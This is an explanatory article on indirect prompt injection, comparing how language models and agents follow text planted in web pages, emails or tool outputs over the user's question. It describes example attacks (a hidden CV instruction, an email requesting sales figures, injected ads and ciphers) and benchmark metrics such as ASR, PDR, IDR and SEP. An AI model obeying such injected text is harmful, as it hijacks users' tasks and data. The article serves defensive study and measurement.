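# Why language models differ in following injected text instead of the user's question

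## What does it mean for a model to follow injected text instead of the user?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model. An attacker places text in something the model will read on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, to change what the model does. The user often never sees this text. Some models still carry out the user's request, while others drop it and follow the planted text.

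Suppose a user asks a model when a bridge opened and points it to a web page about the bridge. Someone with access to the page has added a line at the bottom asking who designed the bridge. The page contains both answers, so the model can reply with the year, the designer, both or neither. The question about the year is the user query, and the line about the designer is the injected text. This case is easy to study because the injected line is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it for its content. A real attacker would more likely try to get the user's private data.

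Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) built an experiment on this pattern in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets and added to each supporting passage a different question that the passage could also answer. Because both questions fitted the passage, a model could tell which one the user had asked only from the structure of the prompt. For 100 of the cases, three raters sorted the responses of eight models into five groups: those that addressed only the user's question, only the planted question, both questions, or neither clearly, and refusals. Claude-2 and Zephyr-7B tended to answer both questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the only model that refused, and it did so occasionally.

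Following the injected text instead of the user is one of several possible outcomes. A model can also answer both the user's question and the injected one, which gives both the user and the attacker what they wanted. Any measure of susceptibility, meaning how readily injected text changes a model's output, has to define how to count such answers.

### One sequence of tokens

The question and the page do not reach the model through separate channels. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write the joining step as

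$$P = \mathrm{Combine}(T, C, f(I))$$

The application turns the user's instruction *I* into an instruction for the model, *f(I)*, and fetches external content *C*. It then inserts *f(I)* and *C* into a template *T* to make the prompt *P*. The attacker's text is part of *C*. The model receives *P* as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Role labels give chat models some extra help. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, the application supplies a list of messages, each with a role and content. The usual roles are system (the developer's standing directions, or system prompt), user and assistant. A template joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each message starts or stops. For many models it then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.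 Without this marker, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would do far worse with the other's, because a role label has only the effect that training has given it.

For the bridge question, the sequence might be a system marker, the developer's directions, a user marker, the question about the year, the text of the page, the planted question, and an assistant marker. Li and colleagues arranged theirs roughly this way. They put the page inside the user's message with only a pair of tags around it, so the planted question had the same role label, "user", as the real one. Their system prompt did tell the models to ignore any instructions between the tags. Applications that call tools often put the page in a separate message with the role "tool", which indicates more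 clearly that the text didn't come from the user.

Developers can also rank the roles. According to OpenAI, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives every instruction an authority level, and the model should prioritize instructions with higher authority. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rule from an early version that, by default, the model must treat instructions inside tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text as information and not as instructions. Under that rule, the assistant reading the bridge page should give the year.

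But nothing in a model's basic design makes it follow this rule. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the first step of processing, where a standard model looks up each token in a table and converts it into a list of numbers, its embedding. A token gets the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. The model therefore has to learn in training how to tell from the surrounding text which tokens to act on and which merely to process.

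In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels and delimiters as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for models that put instructions and data in one shared space without enforcing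 a separation.

That proof is only about perfect resistance, though, so one model can still be much better than another at resisting injection. The models' shared design explains why injection is possible, but not why two models with that design behave differently when they read the same page.

Changing the design seems to help, but it doesn't stop all attacks. In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues apply a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the application has marked as data, so the token's role is visible from the first layer onward. They fine-tuned several models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, on ordinary instruction data without examples of attacks, and compared them with standard versions that already had special markers around the data. Averaged across models, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected text) fell from 14.7%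 to 4.9% on one set of text attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

Yi and colleagues conjecture that models follow injected text both because they cannot reliably distinguish background information from instructions and because they lack the awareness that they should not carry out instructions found in external content. A model with the first problem needs clearer boundaries, but the second problem needs a different remedy because a model may recognize the boundary and still answer the planted question.

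### Direct injection, false claims and jailbreaks

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) calls an injection direct when the attacker types the text into the model's input, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in a source that the application will later retrieve. In David C's example of an indirect injection, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

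The same thing can happen without an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes a case from June 2024 in his post series *Prompt injection*. A chatbot answered questions using the documentation for one of his software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The documentation included a sample prompt requesting that character, and the search step had selected it as the closest match to the question. The sample prompt reached the model by the same route an attacker would use.

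Injected instructions also differ from injected false claims. If the bridge page gives the wrong year and the assistant repeats it, the assistant has been misled, but it has still answered the user's question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are models that take actions through tools: even if a system could completely separate instructions from data, hostile data could still corrupt what the agent does, for instance through the values it passes to a tool. An injected instruction to give the wrong year and a false statement of the year may produce the same reply, and someone who sees only the reply cannot tell which one caused it. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by planting a question with its own distinct answer.

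In jailbreaking, the user attacks the model's safety training to get an answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. A filter trained on jailbreaks screens for requests that are dangerous in themselves, so it may well let through an email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to some address. That request would be normal coming from the user and is a problem only because someone else wrote it.

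Not everyone separates the terms this way. The US standards agency NIST classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison, in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*, calls a misclassification. The two do overlap, because some chat applications implement their safety rules as text in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and techniques devised for jailbreaking can also defeat defences against injection. OpenAI traces both problems to the same root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. The distinction still matters for comparing models, because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may answer a harmless question that the user never asked.

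### Two senses of "attention"

People often say that a model "paid attention to" the injected text. This can mean that the model followed the injected text instead of the user's query, which anyone can check by reading the output. It can also refer to attention weights, which are numbers inside the network.

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, contains many small units called attention heads. When a head processes the token at position *i*, it compares that token with each token up to that point and gives each one a weight:

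$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a vector computed from the current token and *k<sub>j</sub>* is a vector computed from token *j*. *q<sub>i</sub>* is called the "query" vector, but it is unrelated to the user's query. The product of the two vectors is a matching score, and *d*, the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores in a sensible range. The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Together, these two steps are called softmax.

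Take a head that has just three tokens to weigh, with scores after scaling of 1, 0 and 2:

| Token comes from | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user query | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the page's own text | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| the injected text | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

Two thirds of this head's weight falls on the injected text. The weights sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. If the score of the user's token rose from 1 to 2, the injected token's weight would drop to 0.47 even though its own score stayed the same.

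The attention weights set how much the head takes from each token, and a further set of vectors, the "values", determines what it takes. The head's output is the weighted sum of these vectors. Suppose that one number in each vector pushes the model towards answering the planted question when it is positive and away from it when it is negative, and that this number is zero for the other two tokens. If it is +1 for the injected token, the head contributes +0.67. If it is −1, perhaps because earlier layers have marked the line as part of a web page, the head contributes −0.67, even though the attention weights are the same. This example covers only one head, while a real model has hundreds or thousands, spread over many layers.

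A model can attend strongly to injected text without obeying it, because it must read the text to translate it or warn the user about it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) labelled the outcomes of 2,000 attacks on each of two models. They did not count an attack as successful if the response merely quoted, described, translated or warned about the injected text. They treat the presence of an injection, the model's internal recognition of it and the attack's success as distinct events. Whether the weights of particular attention heads still help to predict success is an empirical question.

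The two senses are easy to confuse. Yi and colleagues found that attacks related to the user's task succeeded more often than unrelated ones, and suggested that the model's attention mechanism might favour task-relevant information. This explanation is a guess about the network's internals based on success rates, though it may be right.

### Open-weight models, closed models and three explanations

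Checking such a guess requires access to the network. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and inspect its parameters, the numbers set during training. Gupta and Tembey used two such models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and could read every attention weight. Outsiders can use a closed model only by sending text to its developer's service and getting text back. The service may include filters they cannot see, so a test of a closed model is, strictly speaking, a test of the whole service.

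Size and capability are one possible explanation for the differences between models, but they could make a model either more or less likely to follow injected text. Shayegani and colleagues hold that bigger models are more susceptible because they are better at following instructions, including those buried in data. However, a more capable model might also be better at understanding how a prompt is structured and whose question it is supposed to answer.

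Training may also explain some of the difference. Models learn what role labels mean during training, and developers can train them specifically to handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI reports that this training made its models more robust to injections in tool outputs.

The remaining possible explanation is how the model is released. A closed service can screen inputs and outputs. With open weights, an attacker can compute directly how a change in the injected text would change the output, whereas attacking a closed model usually requires trial and error or developing the attack on a substitute model.

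These explanations are hard to separate because the properties tend to occur together. Of the eight models that Li and colleagues compared, the two closed ones, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2, were also the two largest by the listed sizes (the figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo is unconfirmed), and their developers did not publish the training data. A difference between those two and the six open-weight models could come from their being closed, their size, or their training data.

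## How can a preference for the user's question be measured?

Most prompt injection benchmarks report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses code to decide whether an attempt succeeded. The benchmark gives an agent simulated tools for email, banking, travel and office chat, and combines 97 user tasks with various attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, a short program checks the simulated environment, for instance to see whether money has gone to the attacker's account. A second language model could judge the outcome instead, but an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

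Even a program can count an attack as successful when the injected text did not cause the model's behaviour. An agent may query a database during an attack because the user's task requires it, so *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) checks the arguments of each tool call as well as the tool's name. A model may also meet the attacker's goal by coincidence, for example by giving a scientific paper the favourable review the attacker wanted. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark built on long inputs, therefore includes a condition with no injection. In that condition, one model met the attacker's goal in 3% of cases on the paper-review task.

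An agent that stops working whenever it reads a planted instruction has an attack success rate of zero, but it doesn't complete the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report two other measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without any of the side effects the attacker wanted. Most of their models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. This loss measures the harm to the user but not its cause, because an agent fails the test whether it obeys the attacker or gives up.

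Scoring rules can also lower ASR and utility together. In *Heads of Security* (2026), an agent that exceeds 12,288 tokens in a run is scored as failing both the user's task and the injected one. A verbose model could therefore get a lower ASR without resisting any injections. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in ASR often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended property poorly.

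### Scoring both questions

The experiment by Li and colleagues, in which each passage answers both the user's question and a planted one, allows a finer comparison because a researcher can score the same response twice. Call the model's accuracy on the user's questions Acc when there is no injection and Adv when there is one. Adv' is its accuracy on the injected questions. Two measures follow, the performance drop rate (PDR) and the instruction discrimination rate (IDR):

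$$\mathrm{PDR} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc} - \mathrm{Adv}}{\mathrm{Acc}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IDR} = \frac{\mathrm{Adv}}{\mathrm{Adv} + \mathrm{Adv'}}$$

PDR is the fraction of its original accuracy that the model loses, so lower is better. IDR is the user's share of all the correct answers that the model gives under attack, so higher is better. These measures can disagree with ASR, as two invented models show:

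| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Acc: user's question, no attack | 80% | 40% |
| Adv: user's question, under attack | 60% | 10% |
| Adv': injected question, under attack | 20% | 5% |
| PDR | 25% | 75% |
| IDR | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ASR | 20% | 5% |

Under attack, model A loses 20 of its 80 points and model B loses 30 of its 40. Three quarters of A's correct answers under attack are to the user's question, compared with two thirds of B's. A looks more robust by both measures. But if an attack counts as successful when the model correctly answers the injected question, the attack success rate (ASR) is the same as Adv', and B looks four times safer.

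Someone who cares only about what an attacker can obtain would rank B first, while someone who wants their questions answered would rank A first. But B's low ASR is weak evidence that it prefers the user's question. Its correct answers to the user's and injected questions add up to only 15%, so in at least 85% of cases it answers neither correctly. The injected text mostly disrupts B's answers without getting it to answer the injected question.

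PDR covers only the user's question, so a model that loses accuracy because the injected question confuses it can have the same PDR as one that answers the injected question instead. IDR leaves out every case in which the model answers neither question correctly, so a model that gets one user question in a hundred right and no injected question right has a perfect IDR of 1.

When responses answer both questions, the results can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a model always answers the user's question correctly and then answers the injected question correctly. If the rule accepts any response that contains the right answer, the model's PDR is 0, its IDR is 0.5 and its ASR is 100%. If the rule requires an exact match with the reference answer, the same responses may score zero on both questions. Some models in the experiment did tend to answer both, so the choice of rule can matter in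 practice. Publishing Acc, Adv and Adv' alongside the two ratios gives readers much more information about how a model responded.

### The same instruction in two places

Another approach is to test whether the position of an instruction changes what the model does with it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define an instruction-data separation (SEP) score on this principle. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and an unrelated instruction *x*, which they call the probe. They run the model once with the probe in the data part and once with it in the instruction part, and compare the outputs:

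$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\, D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

Here *g* gives the model's distribution over possible outputs, *D* measures the difference between two distributions, and the expectation averages over tasks, data and probes. A model that only joined the two parts together would behave identically in both runs and score 0.

Nobody can list all of a model's possible outputs, so in practice the researchers look for a single telltale word. In one case the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" has no place in a sentiment label. If it appears, the model has answered the probe. The working version of the score is then

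$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{\text{probes answered in the instruction part but not in the data part}}{\text{probes answered in the instruction part}}$$

The SEP dataset contains 9,160 such cases. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Of the probes it answered in the instruction part, it also answered nearly four fifths when they were in the data part. With a prompt that specified which part to obey, it scored 95.3%, so the score depends on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 helped generate the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

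Another weakness of the plain prompt is that the instructions are in the system message and the data is in the user message. Developers train chat models to respond to users, so a model that answers a probe in the user message isn't clearly making a mistake.

The denominator partly prevents the score from rewarding weak models, because a probe that the model cannot answer anywhere does not count in its favour. But Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, still reached 92.4% with its best prompt while answering only 15.3% of the probes in the instruction part, so its score rests on about 1,400 of the 9,160 cases. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models score well partly because they struggle to do two tasks at once. The score also does not measure whether the model did the original task, so in the crow example, gibberish would pass if it did not contain "murder".

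SEP scores seem somewhat related to how often attacks succeed. In the ASIDE experiments, Zverev and colleagues rotated the embeddings of data tokens, and SEP scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the standard versions of the models. Average attack success fell on all four sets of indirect attacks, though on one of them it fell only from 45% to 36%.

### Sensitivity to any context

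All the measures so far depend on the model's final output. A context, meaning any text placed before a query, can also make an answer less likely without replacing it. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, give the example of a context that lowers the probability of a model's most likely answer from 95% to 51%. That answer is still the most likely one, so counting changed answers would miss the effect.

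A score from Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, captures such shifts. They define the susceptibility of a query *q* as

$$\chi(q) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid c, q)\,\|\,p(A \mid q)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The first distribution, *p(A | c, q)*, gives the probability of each answer after the model has read the context *c*. The second, *p(A | q)*, is the average of these distributions over all contexts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the first is from the second, and the score is the average of this divergence over contexts. The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A score of 0 means the choice of context doesn't affect the answer probabilities. The score is highest when the context fully determines the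 answer, and it then equals the entropy of the answers, a measure of how uncertain they are overall.

The score measures how much the model's answer varies from one context to another. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 90% on a yes-no question after one context and 10% after another. If the two contexts are equally likely, the average is 50%. Each divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, and so is the score. The maximum here would be 0.69. If both contexts had moved the model to 90%, the score would be 0, even if the model would have answered "no" without any context.

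Calculating it is slow, because every context requires another run of the model. Du and colleagues sampled 600 contexts per query and looked only at the probabilities of the next token. Liu and colleagues avoid the sampling by asking how sharply the answer distribution changes when the query's embedding moves slightly. For a small shift *δ*, the divergence from the model's answer to the bare query is approximately

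$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} J\,\delta$$

where *J*, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the answer probabilities are to movement in each direction. If contexts push the embedding equally in all directions, the average depends only on the sum of *J*'s diagonal entries. That sum is the Fisher susceptibility. Calculating it was 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts.

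Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about directions has no theoretical basis, so they tested the shortcut against the sampled score. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.76 for open questions but only 0.47 for yes-no questions.

The wording of a query had a large effect. For the same model, open queries phrased as questions ("Who performed this song?") had an average sampled susceptibility of 0.27, while those phrased as sentences to complete ("This song is performed by") averaged 1.05. The Fisher version, which is on a different scale, gave 0.04 and 0.14. One likely reason is that an unfinished sentence has more plausible continuations, so a context can change the answer more easily. The sampled averages differ almost fourfold, whereas the highest overall average among the 14 models in the study was only about twice the lowest. Comparing models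 would therefore mean little unless the queries had the same form.

Liu and colleagues also found, from two pairs of models, that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raises susceptibility. The overall average rose from 0.34 to 0.57 for LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 for LLaMA-3-8B, whose score on yes-no questions fell. The 0.57 is puzzling because the separate scores for open and yes-no queries, 0.61 and 0.23, average to about 0.42, though that would still be an increase from 0.34.

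A rise of this kind is not necessarily bad. The contexts in the study were plain statements, such as a sentence naming the capital of a country, and contained no instructions. A model that reads a page about a bridge and takes the opening year from it has let the context change its answer, as the user wanted. Liu and colleagues connect the increase with tuned models' better use of information in their input. Using injected instructions as the contexts would make the score a closer measure of prompt injection, but the score would also rise for a model that responded to them by warning its user, because the warning would change its answer.

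### Resisting an injection and failing to carry it out

Every measure based on successful attacks has the problem illustrated by Model B, that a model can be safe because it is incompetent. One remedy is to give the model the injected task directly and see how well it does. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) does this for seven language tasks. When the injected task was to write a summary, GPT-4 scored between 0.38 and 0.42 under attack, measured by word overlap with a reference summary. It scored 0.41 when asked for the summary directly, so its summaries under attack were about as good as it could produce, and the scores don't indicate partial resistance.

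The same work also compares the model's response under attack with its response to the direct request. An attack therefore does not score lower on this "matching rate" just because the model is bad at the task. For GPT-4's summaries, the rate was between 0.76 and 0.83.

Suppose that model A got 80% of the injected questions right when asked them directly, and model B got 40%. Under attack, A answered 20% of them, a quarter of its direct score, and B answered 5%, an eighth. B still looks safer, but by a factor of two instead of four. Even the corrected comparison may overstate B's safety, because a weak model may be able to answer one question at a time but fail when given two at once.

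For agents, a single success rate also doesn't show where an attack failed. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) sorts outcomes into refusal by the model, partial delivery of the malicious content, interception by the software around the model, and full success. Only a refusal shows that the model itself resisted, but an interception lowers the success rate just as much.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, measures how often injected text diverts an agent from the user's task separately from how often the attack reaches its goal. Attacks reached their goal at the same rate, 2.4%, against agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and GPT-4o mini, but injected text diverted the Claude agent in 51.2% of cases and the GPT-4o mini agent in 33.3%.

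*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between attempting and completing an attack, for agents that operate a whole computer. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92% of cases and completed it in 66%, where a case counted if any of three runs succeeded. Attempts are harder to check with a program than completed attacks, so the researchers used a language model to judge them, though an injection might mislead it.

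An agent may also avoid an attack because it never reaches the injected text. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to reach the page that held this text, so Liao and colleagues added a setting in which the agent starts on that page. On 50 high-risk tasks, attacks on a computer-use agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time when the agent started on the page, but only half the time when it had to navigate there itself.

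They then inspected the failed attacks from the full-length runs by hand. The attack success rate was 50% for both the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent and a later agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 25 attacks that failed against the older agent, 15 failed because it got lost on the way to the injected text, 7 because it could not finish the attacker's task, and 3 because it ignored the injection. In all 25 attacks that failed against the newer agent, it recognised the injection and kept to the user's task. Better navigation alone would probably have raised the older agent's attack success rate.

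## Why did the first two comparisons disagree about closed models?

Two early comparisons, both begun in 2023, reached nearly opposite conclusions about closed models. In the experiment that planted a second answerable question in each passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-2 were clearly more robust than six open-weight models. Yi and colleagues tested 25 models on a benchmark called BIPIA, and the only two closed models had the highest attack success rates (ASR), with GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both studies tested, second.

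These models are now several generations old, but the disagreement shows how much a ranking can depend on the test. The two tests probably exposed different weaknesses. Weak models tended to answer whichever question came last, which made them vulnerable to the planted questions. BIPIA's attacks often involved more elaborate tasks, which able models were better at carrying out. The published data support parts of this explanation, and the rest is conjecture.

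### Two sets of results

In *Do you really follow me?*, an earlier version of the planted-question study, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested 11 models on 500 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. To imitate an assistant that searches the web, they put the user's question first in each prompt, followed by search results whose last line was the injected question. GPT-4 wrote the injected questions and their answers from the passages in those results.

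On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the user's questions fell from 39.2% to 29.2% under attack, and it answered only 2.0% of the injected questions. The accuracy of Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, fell from 38.4% to 2.6%, and it answered 45.8% of the injected questions. These figures count only answers that match the reference exactly.

Even here, not every closed model was far ahead. The closed GPT-3 answered 19.8% of the injected questions, close to the 22.4% for the open-weight LLaMA-30B. Larger open-weight models did not always do better than smaller ones either. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat lost 68.0% of its accuracy, while LLaMA-30B, less than half its size, lost 43.5%. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat lost 41.5% and LLaMA-30B lost 69.3%. In the later version of the study, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat again did worse than some smaller models.

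The 34.8% loss that the earlier version lists for Claude-v1 on TriviaQA looks like a mistake, because the accuracies beside it, 66.8% without an attack and 61.0% with one, give a loss of 8.7%.

BIPIA covers five tasks: answering questions about emails, about news pages and about tables, summarising articles, and fixing code. Its test set combines each of 400 pieces of content with 75 injected instructions, or 50 if the content is code. Each combination is used three times, with the instruction at the start, middle or end of the content, which makes 86,250 prompts in all. Depending on the attack, Yi and colleagues checked whether it succeeded by searching the response for a telltale string, asking another model to judge the response, or detecting its language.

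In Yi and colleagues' later results, GPT-4 had an ASR of 31.0% and GPT-3.5-turbo 26.2%. They also compared each model's ASR with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Higher-rated models tended to have a higher ASR. The Pearson correlation, which is 0 when there is no linear relationship and 1 when there is a perfect positive one, was 0.64 overall, 0.66 on the text tasks and about zero on the code task.

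Five models appear under the same names in the early versions of both studies. The first three columns of figures come from Natural Questions:

| Model | User's question, no attack | User's question, under attack | Injected question, under attack | ASR on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.2% | 29.2% | 2.0% | 16.9% (later 26.2%) |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 49.4% | 15.8% | 41.0% | 18.7% |
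| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 49.2% | 14.8% | 41.8% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 47.6% | 6.6% | 41.2% | 15.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 38.4% | 2.6% | 45.8% | 12.9% |

The two comparisons also disagree about an open model, Vicuna-13B, which was the most susceptible of the five to planted questions and the least susceptible to BIPIA's attacks.

### Did the closed models change?

In the first version of BIPIA, from December 2023, GPT-4 had an ASR of 17.4% and GPT-3.5-turbo 16.9%, both below LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. In the later version, the figures for both closed models were much higher, while those for all 23 open-weight models were the same as before. OpenAI may have updated its models between the two rounds, since a developer can replace the model behind a service without changing its name, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. Or Yi and colleagues may have run or graded the closed models differently. The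 later tables still give an average ASR of 11.79%, which is the average of the original figures. With the new figures, it would be about 12.7%.

The link between ability and susceptibility depends heavily on these two models. In the first version, the overall correlation was 0.52, but for the 23 open-weight models alone it was about 0.40, calculated from the published figures. That correlation is still positive but loose, and the highest-rated open-weight model, WizardLM-70B, had an ASR of only 8%.

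A change of version cannot explain the whole disagreement. GPT-3.5-turbo was the third most susceptible of the 25 models in BIPIA's first results, but it was among the most robust in both versions of the study by Li and colleagues, the later of which used the 1106 release. An update to a closed model also would not explain why Vicuna-13B ranked at opposite ends of the two comparisons, although the two groups may have used different releases of Vicuna.

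### Different measures

Li and colleagues reported lost accuracy (PDR) and Yi and colleagues reported ASR, but this difference doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost far less accuracy than Vicuna-13B and answered far fewer of the injected questions, so its ASR would have been lower too. The exact-match rule didn't create the gap either, since a more lenient score for answers to the injected questions, based on shared words, is 9.1 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 67.6 for Vicuna-13B.

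The measure may matter more for Claude-2, which tended to answer both questions. BIPIA would probably count such a response as a successful attack, while an exact-match rule might not. In the earlier version of the planted-question study, raters read responses to prompts in which the injected text was an unrelated instruction. They found that GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3, Claude-v1 and LLaMA-30B mostly kept to the user's question or refused to answer. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the raters' judgments largely agreed with the automatic scores.

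### Different injected requests

The kind of request the attacker makes can by itself change the ranking. Li and colleagues also tested the same models on Natural Questions with random instructions unrelated to the passage, such as listing combinations of items. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat lost 8.5% of its accuracy, the smallest loss of the 11 models, compared with 69.9% when the injected text was a question about the passage. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 15.8%, compared with 25.5%. With the random instructions, four models, three of them open-weight, had smaller losses than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

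BIPIA's requests are different again. Some of its text attacks set the model an unrelated task. Others change the form of the answer, such as by having it written in a cipher, backwards or in a rare language. A third group adds material to the answer, such as an advertisement or false information. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo were more likely to follow attacks that changed or added to the answer than attacks that set an unrelated task. Yi and colleagues suggest that a model may accept such requests more easily because they do not conflict with the user's request. For example, a model can summarise an article and still add an advertisement at the end.

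Some of these requests also take skill. A model that tries to encode its answer and produces nonsense has followed the injected text, but the attack may well count as a failure. Answering an injected question about the passage takes much less skill, since the model can copy a phrase as its answer. Vicuna-13B answered more of the injected questions under attack than it answered of the user's questions when there was no attack. A lack of skill could therefore lower weak models' ASR on BIPIA but have little effect on the planted-question test. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require testing each model on the same requests given directly.

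The results on individual tasks are mixed. In BIPIA's first version, questions about emails and news pages both resemble the planted-question test fairly closely, but only the email results seem to agree with it. GPT-4's ASR was 2.6% on email questions, the second lowest of the 25 models, and 12.1% on news questions, the fifth highest. Across the four text tasks, five open-weight models had a higher ASR than either closed model. The code task, where GPT-4's ASR was 52.8%, had pushed the closed models up the overall ranking.

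That changed in the later version. Code makes up less than 9% of the prompts, so even an ASR of 100% on code would have added only about four percentage points to GPT-4's overall figure. That figure rose by almost 14 points, so most of the increase must have come from the text tasks.

The harmful content in BIPIA's attacks is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Many of the attacks ask for scams, misinformation or malicious code, which safety training might lead a model to refuse, while the planted questions are harmless. If refusals had driven the results and the closed models had the stronger safety training, they should have done better on BIPIA than on the planted questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo did worse.

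### Where the question and the injected text were

Li and colleagues put the user's question before the search results and the injected question at the end of the results, so the injected question was the last thing a model read before answering. In BIPIA's prompts for emails, news pages and tables, the user's question comes last, after the content.

Both groups tested the effect of position by moving the injected text within the content. Li and colleagues tried the start, the middle, the end and a random place, and found that injected text at the end was the hardest for models to resist, especially for Falcon-40B and Vicuna-13B. They took this to suggest that these models may be continuing the text from the last question instead of identifying whose question it is. Yi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Vicuna models, and found that attacks at the end succeeded most often,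 followed by those at the start and then the middle. They suggest that most instructions in the training data may come at the end of an example, which would teach models to look for them there.

Neither group measured attention weights, so their results do not establish which part of the network is responsible.

Li and colleagues used the end position for their main results, while BIPIA's overall figures average all three positions. This probably widened the gap between weak and able models in the planted-question test. In the later version of their study, Li and colleagues also tried putting the user's question after the search results, and concluded that the less robust models focus too much on the end of the prompt. A model that does this would be at a disadvantage in their main test but partly protected in most of BIPIA's text tasks.

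BIPIA's summarisation task gives a rough check, because its prompt has no user question after the article. The average ASR was 19.7% for summaries, compared with 6.2% for questions about news pages. Yi and colleagues also point to the prompt as a possible reason. The difference was especially large for some of the weaker models:

| Model | Questions about news pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.1% | 20.5% |
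| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 10.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT4All-13B-Snoozy | 4.7% | 31.6% |
| OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B | 3.2% | 31.8% |

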